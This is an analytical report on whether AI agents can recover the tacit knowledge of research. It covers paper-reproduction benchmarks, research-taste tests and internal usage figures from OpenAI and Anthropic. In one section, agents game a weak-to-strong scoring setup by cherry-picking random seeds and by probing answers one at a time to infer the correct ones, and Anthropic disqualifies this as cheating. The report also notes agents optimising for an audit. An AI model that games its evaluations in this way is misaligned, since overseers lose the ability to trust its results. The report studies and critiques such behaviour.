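The code behind a paper has to include decisions that the text can leave out. For example, the text may say that the researchers normalized their data without giving the method, but the program has to use a specific one, and the choice can change the results. Anyone who reproduces the paper has to fill in such gaps, as physicists did when they tried to build a TEA laser from published articles. Reproduction therefore tests unwritten knowledge without relying on people to describe their own skill. Agents can also repeat the test many times under the same conditions, which Collins couldn't arrange for laser builders.

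### A ladder of resources

In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a formal definition of tacit knowledge and built PaperRepro, an agent system that tries to recover it. They define four sets of resources, each containing the one before. Each of the three steps to a larger set lets an agent settle decisions it couldn't settle before, and they name these three groups of decisions after Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge.

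| Set | What the agent has | Name for decisions first settled here |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | The paper | Not tacit |
| R₁ | R₀, plus the papers it cites and their code | Relational |
| R₂ | R₁, plus feedback from running its own attempts | Somatic |
| R₃ | R₂, plus the code and results of many papers that share the same practices | Collective |

Let Φ be the set of decisions needed to reproduce a paper's code. A decision φ in Φ counts as tacit if

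the agent cannot determine φ from R₀, but can determine φ from R₃

One of their examples is PGL, a system that recommends products using pictures and text. PGL links each product to the ones most similar to it. A programmer has to decide whether to compute these links once and freeze them or keep recomputing them during training. If the paper doesn't make this clear, an agent with R₁ can look at the code of related papers, where it finds that FREEDOM freezes the links and LATTICE recomputes them. PaperRepro scores each candidate by how relevant its paper is, and adds 0.15 if the code can be reused unchanged. FREEDOM gets 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. LATTICE's code would need adapting, so it gets no bonus and scores 0.37. The agent therefore freezes the links, as PGL's official code does.

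This decision is relational under the definition. If no related paper had released its code, the agent could have moved up to R₂, run both versions and compared their scores with those in the paper. If the scores had been too close to tell which version the paper used, the agent could have used R₃ to find out what most recommendation systems of this type do.

### Forty papers

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers released since the start of 2025, covering recommendation, time-series tasks such as forecasting, and graph learning, which deals with data about networks. All the systems compared used Claude Opus 4.5. Before the test, PaperRepro practised on 191 mostly older papers. It grouped similar papers and recorded practices that recurred in about half of a group, keeping only those that also improved its results on 30 further papers.

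The main measure was the difference in performance between the official code and the agent's code:

gap = |official score − agent's score| ÷ the larger of the two scores

If the official code scores 0.80 and the agent's code scores 0.72, the gap is 10 percent. Code that doesn't run has a gap of 100 percent. Code that scores higher than the official code also has a gap, because the aim is to match it.

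PaperRepro's gap averaged 10.04 percent and ranged from 3 percent on long-term forecasting to 25 percent on anomaly detection. The best earlier system, AutoReproduce, which also retrieves code from cited papers, averaged 34.72 percent, and a simple general-purpose agent averaged about 80 percent. Experts who read the code rated PaperRepro's code more faithful and complete than AutoReproduce's, at 8.49 out of 10 against 6.23.

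The researchers then removed one component at a time to see how much the gap grew.

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without detailed comparison with related papers' code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without notes from practice on other papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without the step that selects relevant papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without feedback from running the code | 49.6% | 52.3% |

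Feedback mattered most, but these figures don't measure each kind's share of the missing knowledge. For recommendation, the four increases add up to more than 100 percentage points, so the components must depend on one another. For example, an agent that starts from irrelevant code probably learns less from running it.

The notes may explain PaperRepro's entire lead. Without them, it did slightly worse than AutoReproduce, whose gaps in the same two fields were 33.2 and 36.5 percent. Unlike PaperRepro, AutoReproduce had not practised on 191 papers, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in experience.

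PaperRepro could also see the paper's reported scores when it repaired its code, which is help that researchers doing original work don't get. It kept making changes until its own scores were close to the reported ones or it ran out of attempts, so it could have reached the right score through a different decision from the one the original researchers made. The experts' ratings suggest that this didn't usually happen, but they don't rule it out.

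### What the definition misses

By this definition, agents can recover all tacit knowledge, because a decision they can't recover even with R₃ doesn't count as tacit. Polanyi might have thought such a decision the clearest case of tacit knowledge. The study therefore can't measure how much knowledge agents are unable to recover. Li and colleagues also measured scores instead of listing the decisions in each paper and checking how many the agent got right. The remaining gap of 10 percent could come from knowledge the agent couldn't recover, ordinary bugs or random variation between runs.

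What counts as tacit under this definition also depends on the agent. A stronger model might guess from the paper alone that PGL freezes its links. The decision would no longer count as tacit, even though nobody had written it down.

Collins uses "somatic knowledge" to mean skill held in a trained body. Li and colleagues use it to mean something largely unrelated, and their examples include array dimensions, numerical stability and the training schedule. PaperRepro works these out by running the code, reading the errors and scores, and trying again. An experienced engineer might avoid many of the failed attempts, but the agent can do well on the test without learning to avoid them.

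The collective category is closer to what Collins meant, since the agent learns from the practice of a whole field. But he saw no foreseeable way to make collective knowledge explicit, and PaperRepro's notes are explicit, each giving a condition, an action and a reason. The first notes were engineering rules, such as keeping data on the same device, and later ones recommended simpler model designs. Notes compiled with one model also improved other models' results by an average of 9.4 to 13.2 percent.

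I doubt this is evidence against Collins, because the field's usual settings and tricks were probably never collective knowledge in his sense. A researcher could have listed many of them if asked. The notes are easier to oversee than knowledge stored in a model's parameters, because staff can read them.

### PaperBench and CORE-Bench

Two older benchmarks test parts of the same ability. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers without looking at the original code. With help from the papers' authors, they divided the work into 8,316 requirements, which an AI judge marked as met or not. The best agent in their main test scored 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored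 26.6 percent on the same papers. It started faster than the people but made little progress after the first hour.

Papers leave so much unclear that Starace and colleagues gave the agents in PaperBench some of the missing knowledge, in a list of clarifications from each paper's authors. The list is like the telephone call that the American laser builders made before following a detailed article. The agents still struggled, often because they stopped early or used their time badly, so the low scores in 2025 don't show that unwritten knowledge was the main obstacle.

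The latest score is hard to interpret. LLM Stats' *PaperBench*, a page that tracks results, lists 63.5 percent for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 without specifying whether this was on the full benchmark or a cheaper version that checks the code without running it. With the same agent software, o1 scored 43.4 percent on the cheaper version and 24.4 percent on the full one. Newer models may also have been trained on the original code, a risk that Starace and colleagues foresaw.

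A high score on PaperBench may not carry over to other papers either. According to Li and colleagues, the agent system DeepCode had beaten human experts on PaperBench's key measures, but its average gap in their own test was 53 percent. PaperBench gives partial credit for code that fails to reproduce a result, while Li and colleagues' test treats code that doesn't run as a complete failure. Li and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system and may not have got the best out of it.

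*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is an easier test, in which agents get a paper's original code and data and have to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers. In the hardest version, agents get a short guide to the code but no instructions for setting up the software. The agent has to work out which libraries the code needs and how to run it, which the original researchers knew but may never have written down.

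The best agent scored around 20 percent on CORE-Bench when the benchmark was new. In December 2025 its developers reported a score of 95 percent in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Much of the final jump came from changes to the agent software and the grading. Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with the developers' own agent software and 78 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Fixing grading errors accounted for the rest. The developers also dropped one task that had become impossible because its code downloaded data from a web address that no longer worked.

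In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected more errors and removed tasks that agents could solve by finding the answer in an existing file. On the 39 tasks in the revised benchmark, the top agent scored 100 percent and the next four each missed one. Agents did about as well on papers from other fields, including physics and engineering. In a small randomized experiment, people who worked with an agent reproduced results in less than half the time. A fifth of the attempts without an agent reached the three-hour limit, so missing instructions are an obstacle for people too.

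### Search as a substitute for experience

Agents have improved even faster at a test that Anthropic gives each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast.

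The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world speedup. Comparing Claude with a person on the same code is still informative. An engineer learns over years which changes are likely to help, while Claude can make a change, time the code, keep whatever works and repeat.

This kind of search can replace experience more easily when the agent can judge each omitted decision separately. Suppose a paper omits eight decisions, each with three plausible options. If the agent can judge them separately, it needs at most 3 × 8 = 24 trials. If the decisions interact and only the right combination gives a good score, it may need as many as 3⁸ = 6,561 trials.

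When a trial takes one minute, the 24 trials take less than half an hour. Even 6,561 trials take only four and a half days, or a little over two hours on fifty machines. An expert who can narrow the choice to two combinations therefore saves little time. But if each trial takes a month, 24 trials in a row take two years, and the expert cuts that to two months.

Search can also solve problems in a frontier lab's everyday work. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude a little information and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days. Claude's method didn't require having seen the fault before, though someone who had might have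 found it at once.

In that case the search also revealed the cause. Often a search shows only that one setting scores better than another, so the lab has working code but its staff may understand no more about why it works than they did before.

### Mistakes that produce no error

An agent needs a signal that something is wrong before it can search for what is missing. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens without one, using programming tasks that depend on the unwritten conventions of particular software projects. A widely used coding agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 completed only 19.08 percent of the tasks. Giving it the source code of everything the correct solution relied on improved its success rate by only about a fifth.

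In one task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine for documents. The project wraps every search query in a standard template before converting it to numbers, so the documents have to go through the same template or they won't match properly. The function also has to register its language model in a shared directory, or other parts of the program will silently use a default model. The agent knew neither convention, and its code ran without an error but failed every test.

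The agent never looked for either convention, and its record contained no sign that it suspected a gap. This is a different weakness from being unable to work out what is missing. Someone new to the project might make the same mistake, but a colleague reviewing the code could point it out.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, also called PRAXIS, lets the agent practise. It removes existing functions from the project, has the agent rewrite them and compares the outputs of the two versions. The agent gets up to three rounds of corrections and sees the original if it still fails. The agent then writes down what it learned. PRAXIS attaches each note to the relevant code and displays it when an agent later opens that code, because an agent that doesn't know what it lacks won't search for the note.

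Practice raised the agent's success rate from 19.08 to 32.06 percent. When the agent took notes from reading the code instead of practising, the rate was 27.48 percent. With practice, GPT-5.5 improved from 16.03 to 42.75 percent, while Qwen3.6-Plus improved by less than two percentage points. Another system that learned from past attempts did worse than the coding agent did without notes, which Jiang and colleagues attribute partly to its lessons being too general.

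The code that handles queries uses the template, so a careful reader could have worked out that documents need it too. The paper therefore overstates its case when it describes this knowledge as existing only in developers' minds. Two engineers who checked a sample of the notes mostly found them accurate. In this report's terms, the conventions were undocumented, and practice was a way of documenting them. PRAXIS also had the original functions to show it what it had overlooked, and an agent working on a new research problem has no such answer key.

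Asking agents how sure they are doesn't reliably reveal their mistakes. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests on CORE-Bench, agents succeeded 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32 percent. They were no better than chance at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. Their confidence fell when they ran into more errors while working, but the number of errors had no relation to whether the final answer was right. A supervisor who checked only the work that agents were unsure about would therefore miss many of the mistakes.

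### Decisions that only a large run can test

None of these tests involves a decision that can be judged only after weeks of expensive training. Li and colleagues allowed two hours for each attempt. CORE-Bench excluded code that took more than 45 minutes to run. PaperBench gave agents up to 12 hours and one GPU, and the programs they submitted ran for an average of five and a half minutes.

Small trials can mislead, as Marin's did about QK-Norm. An agent that searched the same trials might well have left QK-Norm out too. It could have run far more trials of that kind than the engineers did and still learned nothing about the fault.

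In an Anthropic project on AI safety, agents designed and ran their own experiments and did much better than two human researchers, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Success in small experiments therefore isn't enough to show that agents can judge what will scale. They may be no worse at this than human researchers, whose methods often fail in the same way.

Reproduction tests also begin with a result that someone has already obtained. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) notes that such benchmarks are organized around a known target, so they don't test whether an agent can choose a problem worth solving. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends reproduction to 12 research areas and hides the reference solution from the agent, but the agent still reproduces experiments from an existing paper.

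These studies also don't test how well agents would reproduce a frontier lab's unpublished methods. PaperRepro relied on related papers with public code, and an outsider trying to reproduce a secret training recipe would have few such examples. The lab's own agents might have better resources than any agents in these studies, including internal code, old training logs and records of failed experiments.

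As a partial test, a lab could use those logs to show an agent an old training run up to the point where trouble began, then ask it what to do next. But the logs record only the outcome of the engineers' own decision. If the agent chose differently, the lab would have to pay for another large run to find out whether the agent was right.

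## Tests of research judgement in machines

Agents that reproduce a paper start from a problem someone else chose and solved, whereas testing research taste means scoring decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out. *TastyBench* (2025) divides taste into strategic taste, "picking what mountain to climb on", and tactical taste, choosing how to climb it. Tactical taste includes predicting which idea will work, choosing the next step and designing a line of experiments. The best models now match or beat experts in some tests of these skills, at least when there is a clear score to aim for. Their record on choosing problems is much weaker, though experts themselves hardly agree on which problems to choose.

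### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas would do better. Each pair of ideas, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, came from a conference paper that had compared them. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea was too recent to be in the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1.

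GPT-4.1 picked the winner in only 51.9 percent of pairs, even with a tool for searching earlier papers. After further training on the results of 6,000 older pairs, it was right 77 percent of the time. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and marked a model wrong if it changed its answer, so GPT-4.1 was probably doing a little better than chance before the further training.

They also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the trained system on 29. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raises the human score to 27, two below the system. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each prediction.

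Published papers mostly contain ideas that worked, so the researchers also tested the system on unpublished ideas. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

The most interesting result for tacit knowledge is that GPT-4.1 was more accurate when it was trained without explanations. Wen, Si and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning on past pairs, then trained it on the explanations that led to correct answers. Its accuracy was 48 percent. When they trained it on the results alone, it reached 77 percent but gave no reasons for its choices. They suspect that the explanations were unsound even when the answers were right.

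*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training. Small models trained on past leaderboard results did as well as frontier models or better.

Frontier models can now make useful predictions about small experiments without such training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs. Each model saw the existing code, its score and the proposed change, then predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction of change 82 percent of the time. Its R², which measures how closely predictions track results on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49.

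R² indicates how much a lab would gain by running only the idea a model ranks highest. Under a simple statistical model,

gain from the model's top choice ÷ gain from the best idea = √R²

where both gains are measured from the average idea. The square root of 0.49 is 0.7. If the best idea would raise a score by 10 points more than the average one, Opus 5.5's top choice should raise it by about 7. For Kimi K3, with an R² of 0.13, the figure is about 3.6. Kimi K3 had come close to the frontier on general tests, so those tests may be a poor guide to this kind of judgement.

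All five models underestimated large effects, which are the ones a lab most wants to find. Bansal and colleagues had also asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. That probably made it easier to guess whether a change would help or hurt than it is in ordinary research, where every idea is supposed to help.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested smaller decisions, using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. The sessions dealt with open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models only the session up to each of those moments and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Opus 4.5,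 the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

The main weakness is that Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. A suggestion can be better than a known mistake without being especially good, so the results don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

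The judge was also a Claude model, which might favour suggestions like its own. To check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, so it did not simply side with Claude. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out, while it knew the outcome of the researcher's choice. A judge that marked down known failures and rewarded known successes would produce much the same pair of results, however good the suggestions were.

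The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is harder to dismiss, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. It is reasonable evidence that newer models propose better next steps, but it doesn't show how they compare with people over a whole day's work.

### Designing a line of experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published an attempt to have agents run a whole research project. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each method by

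gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong student model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a method that gets the student to 70 percent recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents then recovered 97 percent in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and costing about $18,000 in computing and model use.

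The agents had some advantages. They worked far more hours than the two people, who were only tuning existing methods. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which answers were correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating.

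People still chose the problem, built the datasets, defined the score and provided working code for the earlier methods. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, reports that agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Even these agents recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two people had.

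The agents had developed their methods on a dataset of chat responses. Their best method also recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, but the second best made coding worse. The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method had recovered 78 percent of the gap in the small experiments, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they applied it too crudely. They tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence about how often agents' ideas would transfer.

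In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

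Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction helps. Agents began from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Both groups had read the same survey of published methods, so this doesn't mean that the agents could do without human ideas. The agents relied heavily on the literature, and for sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed one published approach.

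The follow-up included a more encouraging trial on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 optimised for the same automated audit that produced these figures, so its data may have helped less with problems the audit did not cover.

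An agent can do well in research projects because it codes quickly and never gets tired, even if its judgement is ordinary. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated judgement from these advantages by having models and human experts only describe experiments, while another agent wrote and ran the code. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU to get the best score on an AI research task. There were eight tasks and 24 experts, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. The paper expressed taste as a compute multiplier, which it defined as the computing the expert needed to reach a score divided by the computing the model needed.

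Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Models were still worse than the experts at deciding which results to trust. The strongest human participants started by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Models also seem to depend on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The experts never tried this harder version, and might have slowed down too.

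The researchers also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either, so this isn't good evidence that the models lacked creativity. Forty hours on one GPU may not be enough for invention to be worthwhile.

### Choosing the problem

People set the problem in all of these tests, but Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, let agents choose one within a research area. They gave the agents the literature of four areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026. The standard was how closely the human papers resembled one another. The agents reached about 26 percent of that standard in the literature they cited and 18 percent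 in their ideas.

The agents in *IdeaTaste* often chose problems that people went on to study, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. This seems to conflict with the strong results on designing experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that these agents wrote proposals without running anything, while those in the other studies could try an approach, see the score and change course. The models may also have been weaker, since the six that Zhong and colleagues tested included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

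Agreement with other researchers is an odd measure of taste, since a good researcher may see something everyone else has missed. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas matched no human paper got the worst reviews, so most of them were probably not good ideas that researchers had missed.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests how well models judge research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers rated proposals that Claude had written, and the models had to say which of two the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing correctly 60 percent of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Human experts scored an estimated 77 percent.

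That human score depends on which pairs of proposals the benchmark includes. When the researchers first rated proposals alone, they agreed only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had discarded the less confident judgements. It reached 77 percent only after Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs of proposals with similar ratings. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but the researchers also disagreed about which techniques would work and what mattered. Researchers may share less taste than the term suggests, which would leave less for a machine to learn.

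The models made some of their errors because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on a set of only 18 pairs.

### Whether training can supply taste

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", one that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. It also argues that progress may not require much taste, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. In its summary of the April project, Anthropic adds that agents might make up for poor taste by trying very many ideas.

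In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that AI agents can't retain the kind of tacit knowledge scientists build up as they work. Scientists form hunches, and often believe something before they can explain why. Lee accepts that language models have implicit knowledge too, since ChatGPT identified him as the author of an unpublished essay but could give no specific reason. But a model gains nearly all such knowledge in training, after which its parameters stay fixed. An agent on a long project has to rely on notes, and loses anything it can't write down when a new session begins. Lee compares this to hiring a different temporary worker every week, each of whom leaves notes for the next.

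The agents that Chen and colleagues studied worked almost exactly this way. Each attempt began in a fresh session, with only the written notes, code and scores from earlier attempts. The results kept improving for many attempts, which is evidence against a strong version of Lee's argument. But each attempt took only about half an hour of training and ended with a score, so the agents needed hunches less.

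Models can also gain implicit knowledge from one version to the next. The idea predictor improved from near chance to 77 percent because its developers trained it on past results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest training future agents on the logs of earlier ones, including the dead ends. An agent would still not learn during a project as a scientist does, but its successor could start with some of the knowledge gained from that project.

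Training models in research judgement works best when a lab has many examples with reliable answers. A lab can produce thousands of experimental results, but it may take years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, and experts disagree in the meantime. Training on written criteria for good research is a poor substitute. Spangher and colleagues found that the more a model of people's preferences emphasised written criteria, the less it captured the preferences people could not put into words. Showing models a few examples didn't reliably help either. In Baig and colleagues' tests, models often derived crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

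The argument that progress needs little taste is weaker for frontier training runs, because they cost too much for a lab to try many ideas on them. Somebody also has to decide what to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the main difficulty in safety research to shift from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game, which also takes judgement.

There is a little evidence on whether agents can also do this part. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the two models they tested almost always built their own evaluations. Opus 4.5 mostly used part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. The newer Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained.

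## Usage records from inside the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from their own logs that show how much real work their staff now hand to agents, rather than how well agents do on tasks that researchers prepare.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI adds up the running time of all the agents, including those that other agents start, and counts every eight hours as a workday. That is 24.8 hours of agent time for each person's eight-hour day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Until June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's.

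Running time is a poor measure of output. An hour an agent spends on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as an hour on a good one. An agent may also write in a few minutes what would take a person all day.

Some people at OpenAI use agents far more than others. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure engineers. OpenAI also reports that by June, users at the 99th percentile across the whole company were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of two and a half agents running around the clock.

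The median researcher spent only about $150 a day in June, and most of the rise came after late July. Willison guesses that staff got access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more to run than its predecessor, part of the rise may reflect the higher price.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's six phases to sort its agents' text by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. It kept growing, and by August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of their output.

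This fits what staff say about choosing the direction themselves, but the measure would make planning look small regardless, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for a project can run to thousands of lines. If a researcher asked an agent which of two experiments to run and followed its advice, the exchange would barely affect the measure.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier made these judgements, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

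The published figures don't break down what people did when they intervened. Some may have supplied unwritten knowledge, such as a project's conventions. Others may have spotted a bad approach early or changed their minds about what they wanted. A lab that keeps these exchanges has many examples of an agent lacking something a person knew, and could use them to train its next model.

### Code and open-ended tasks at Anthropic

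In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reached production and that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

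Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model read each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without correction. The rate therefore depends partly on how closely engineers checked the work, since the judge may count a session as a success when an engineer overlooks a mistake and accepts the result.

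Some of the work is too tedious for people to attempt. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because it is hard to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Anyone could check the result by counting errors, without having to understand every fix.

### What it means for Claude to lead

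Anthropic's broadest figure, which covers research as well as code, is an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index in September 2026. It uses an Epoch AI scale that rates each task from 0 to 5.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
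|---|---|---|
| 0–2: not used, marginal or assists | At most speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | Under 10% |
| 3: collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | At least 64% |
| 4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output | About 26% |
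| 5: autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

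Epoch AI calls its ratings on this scale quite subjective. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on how closely a person directed the work, which may be hard to reconstruct from documents. A slightly too generous rater could move a lot of work across that line, since most of it sits just below. But the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is probably too large for generous rating to explain, provided Anthropic used the same method both times.

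*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the definition of "leads" requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it. A task would count as level 4 whether the engineer read every line before approving it or glanced at a test score.

### More code and faster progress

Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the increase, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and his result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

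Amdahl's law gives a sense of how the two numbers could fit together. If coding had taken 57 percent of a researcher's time and agents made it eight times as fast, the whole job would go about twice as fast:

1 ÷ (0.43 + 0.57 ÷ 8) ≈ 2

METR later spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's progress more directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed staffing, computing and test scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

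The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. According to a summary on the website Globaia, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

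Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it means that much of the best evidence about how AI speeds up research is a trade secret.

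The choice of what to publish can also affect the headline figure. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

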